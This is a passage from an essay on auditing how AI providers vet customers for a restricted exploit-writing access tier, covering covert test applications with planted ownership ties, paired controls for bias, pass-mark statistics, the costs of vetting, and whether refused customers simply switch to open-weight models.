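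An AI provider can still catch a bad customer after approval by monitoring the account, and can then close it, whereas a DNA company loses control of its product once it ships. A test that ended at approval would therefore miss this later monitoring.

It isn't clear whether anyone has published a comparable test of an AI provider's customer vetting. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested their access tiers, they measured what customers in each tier could do, not whether they had admitted the right people. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which rates only written commitments, seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

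### An audit for an AI provider

The provider's board, or a regulator with the provider's written consent, could hire outside testers to apply for the exploit-writing tier. The vetting team would know that tests happen but not which applications are tests. A few people outside the team would know which ones are, and at least one of them could block the dangerous capability as soon as the team approves a test account, so that no tester receives the capability.

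The test applicants should be real people with their own passports, working for properly registered companies. Forged documents would be illegal, and the provider can test its document software separately. To create an ownership tie for the reviewers to find, the testers can have a cooperating company own most of the applicant, and the provider can quietly add that company to its own list of restricted parties. The company register stays accurate, and nobody deals with a sanctioned party. The applicant then leaves its owner off the form. This deceives the reviewers but not the provider, because its board has agreed to it.

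For each application from a company with a hidden owner, the testers should submit a matching one from a company without a hidden owner, so that a vetting team can't pass the audit by refusing everybody. The two companies should do similar work and supply equally good evidence, and the testers should choose at random which one gets the hidden owner. They should also vary the wording, staff and dates so that reviewers don't recognise the pair.

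Paired applications can also reveal bias. Suppose a team vets 60 pairs that differ only in whether a director has a Chinese name. It treats both applications alike in 40 pairs, and approves one and refuses the other in the remaining 20. If the name made no difference, the application with the Chinese name would be the one refused in about 10 of those 20 pairs, and in 16 or more of them in only about 0.6% of such audits.

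The board should set the pass mark before the audit starts. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that reviewers miss no more than 10% of planted ties, where a miss means approving an application without finding the hidden owner. If it allows no misses, it needs 29 ties, because a team that misses 10% has about a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of finding them all. But a team that misses only 2% would fail that audit almost half the time. With a larger sample, the board could allow a few misses and keep the same confidence.

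| Planted ties | Misses allowed | Chance that a team missing 10% passes | Chance that a team missing 2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 56% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 88% |
| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 97% |

An audit with 61 ties is a reasonable compromise. Including the twins, it needs 122 applications, or roughly one every working day for six months. The board can hold the twins to the same mark, allowing no more than two wrongful refusals among the 61. A small programme couldn't handle that many tests, so an auditor there would do better to reread every file.

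Passing shows only that the team can find the kinds of ties the testers planted. If 20 of the 61 ties run through three layers of companies and the team finds all 20, its true miss rate for such ties could still be as high as 14%. If every tie appears in an easily searched register, passing is very little evidence that the team can find owners in places with secret records.

To test what happens after approval, testers could have some test companies change owners a few months later, or send harmless requests in a pattern that the provider has agreed to treat as suspicious. They would count the days until the provider asked about the new owner or the requests.

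The provider should commit in advance to publishing the results, even if it fails the audit, but it needs time to fix any weakness before attackers read about it. Edison and colleagues waited more than 90 days after warning the DNA companies before going public. A second audit should follow the repairs, because the eight companies that shipped undisguised fragments show that a warning alone may change nothing.

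### What vetting costs

An audit can show how well vetting works, but not whether its benefits justify the burden on honest applicants. Reliable figures on review times and wrongful refusals are scarce, so this example uses invented numbers. A provider receives 1,000 applications a year for its exploit-writing tier, 20 of them from people who would misuse it. Vetting stops 18 of those 20 but also wrongly refuses 49 of the 980 honest firms (5%). The other 931 honest firms get access after two weeks. A year's access is worth $50,000 to each honest firm.

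| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 1,000 applications, four hours each at $100 an hour | $0.40 million |
| Delay | 931 firms, 14 days without access | $1.79 million |
| Wrongful refusals | 49 firms, a year without access | $2.45 million |
| Total | | $4.64 million |

Vetting is worth its cost if the 18 people it stops would have done more than about $258,000 of damage each, on average. Someone with a working exploit who planned to attack a hospital seems likely to do that much damage, but someone who only wanted to show off to friends does not.

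Honest applicants bear more than 90% of the cost in this example. A provider that considers only its own payroll will therefore employ too few reviewers. If doubling the time spent on each application halved wrongful refusals, the provider would pay $400,000 more and honest firms would save about $1.2 million.

The example also leaves out the people the refused firms would have protected. If one of the 49 firms tests rural hospitals' networks, the harm from a flaw it would have found may far exceed the $50,000 it lost.

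### Do refused customers just go elsewhere?

A refused customer can turn to an open-weight model instead. The Cato Institute argues that this is easier than splitting cash deposits to avoid a bank report, and much harder to spot. It also expects some honest researchers to move to open-weight or foreign models if they think providers are recording their questions for the government.

If half of the 18 people in the example did the same damage with another model, vetting would prevent half as much harm, and the break-even point would double to about $515,000 each. If all 18 did, vetting would prevent no harm and would still inconvenience honest applicants.

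How many can do so depends on how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber abilities. So if a frontier model gains a new ability to write exploits in January, attackers may be able to download an open-weight model with a similar ability between May and August.

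These estimates describe general trends, and a particular ability could spread faster or slower. Refusing the kind of help described in Amazon's report on Fable 5 does not delay attackers, because Kimi K2.7 can already provide it. Running a large model also takes suitable hardware and some skill, so not everyone gains the ability as soon as a model can be downloaded.

Four months of early access can be very useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can search their own systems and repair what they find before attackers have a comparable tool. But a two-week review takes up about 12% of that time, and a defender who is wrongly refused gets no early access at all. A provider should therefore assign most of its reviewers to the first weeks after a release, when quick and accurate decisions are most valuable. A few months help less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually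 takes much longer than repairing software.

Vetting might also lengthen the lag. If some developers of open-weight models improve them by distilling American ones, as Anthropic and the US government allege, then keeping those developers out could slow them down.

Every few months, a provider can test whether the best open-weight models can do what it restricts, using the same tasks it uses to measure its own model. Once an open-weight model does about as well, the provider can drop most of the checks for that ability and move the reviewers to newer abilities. It would still have to refuse sanctioned parties.
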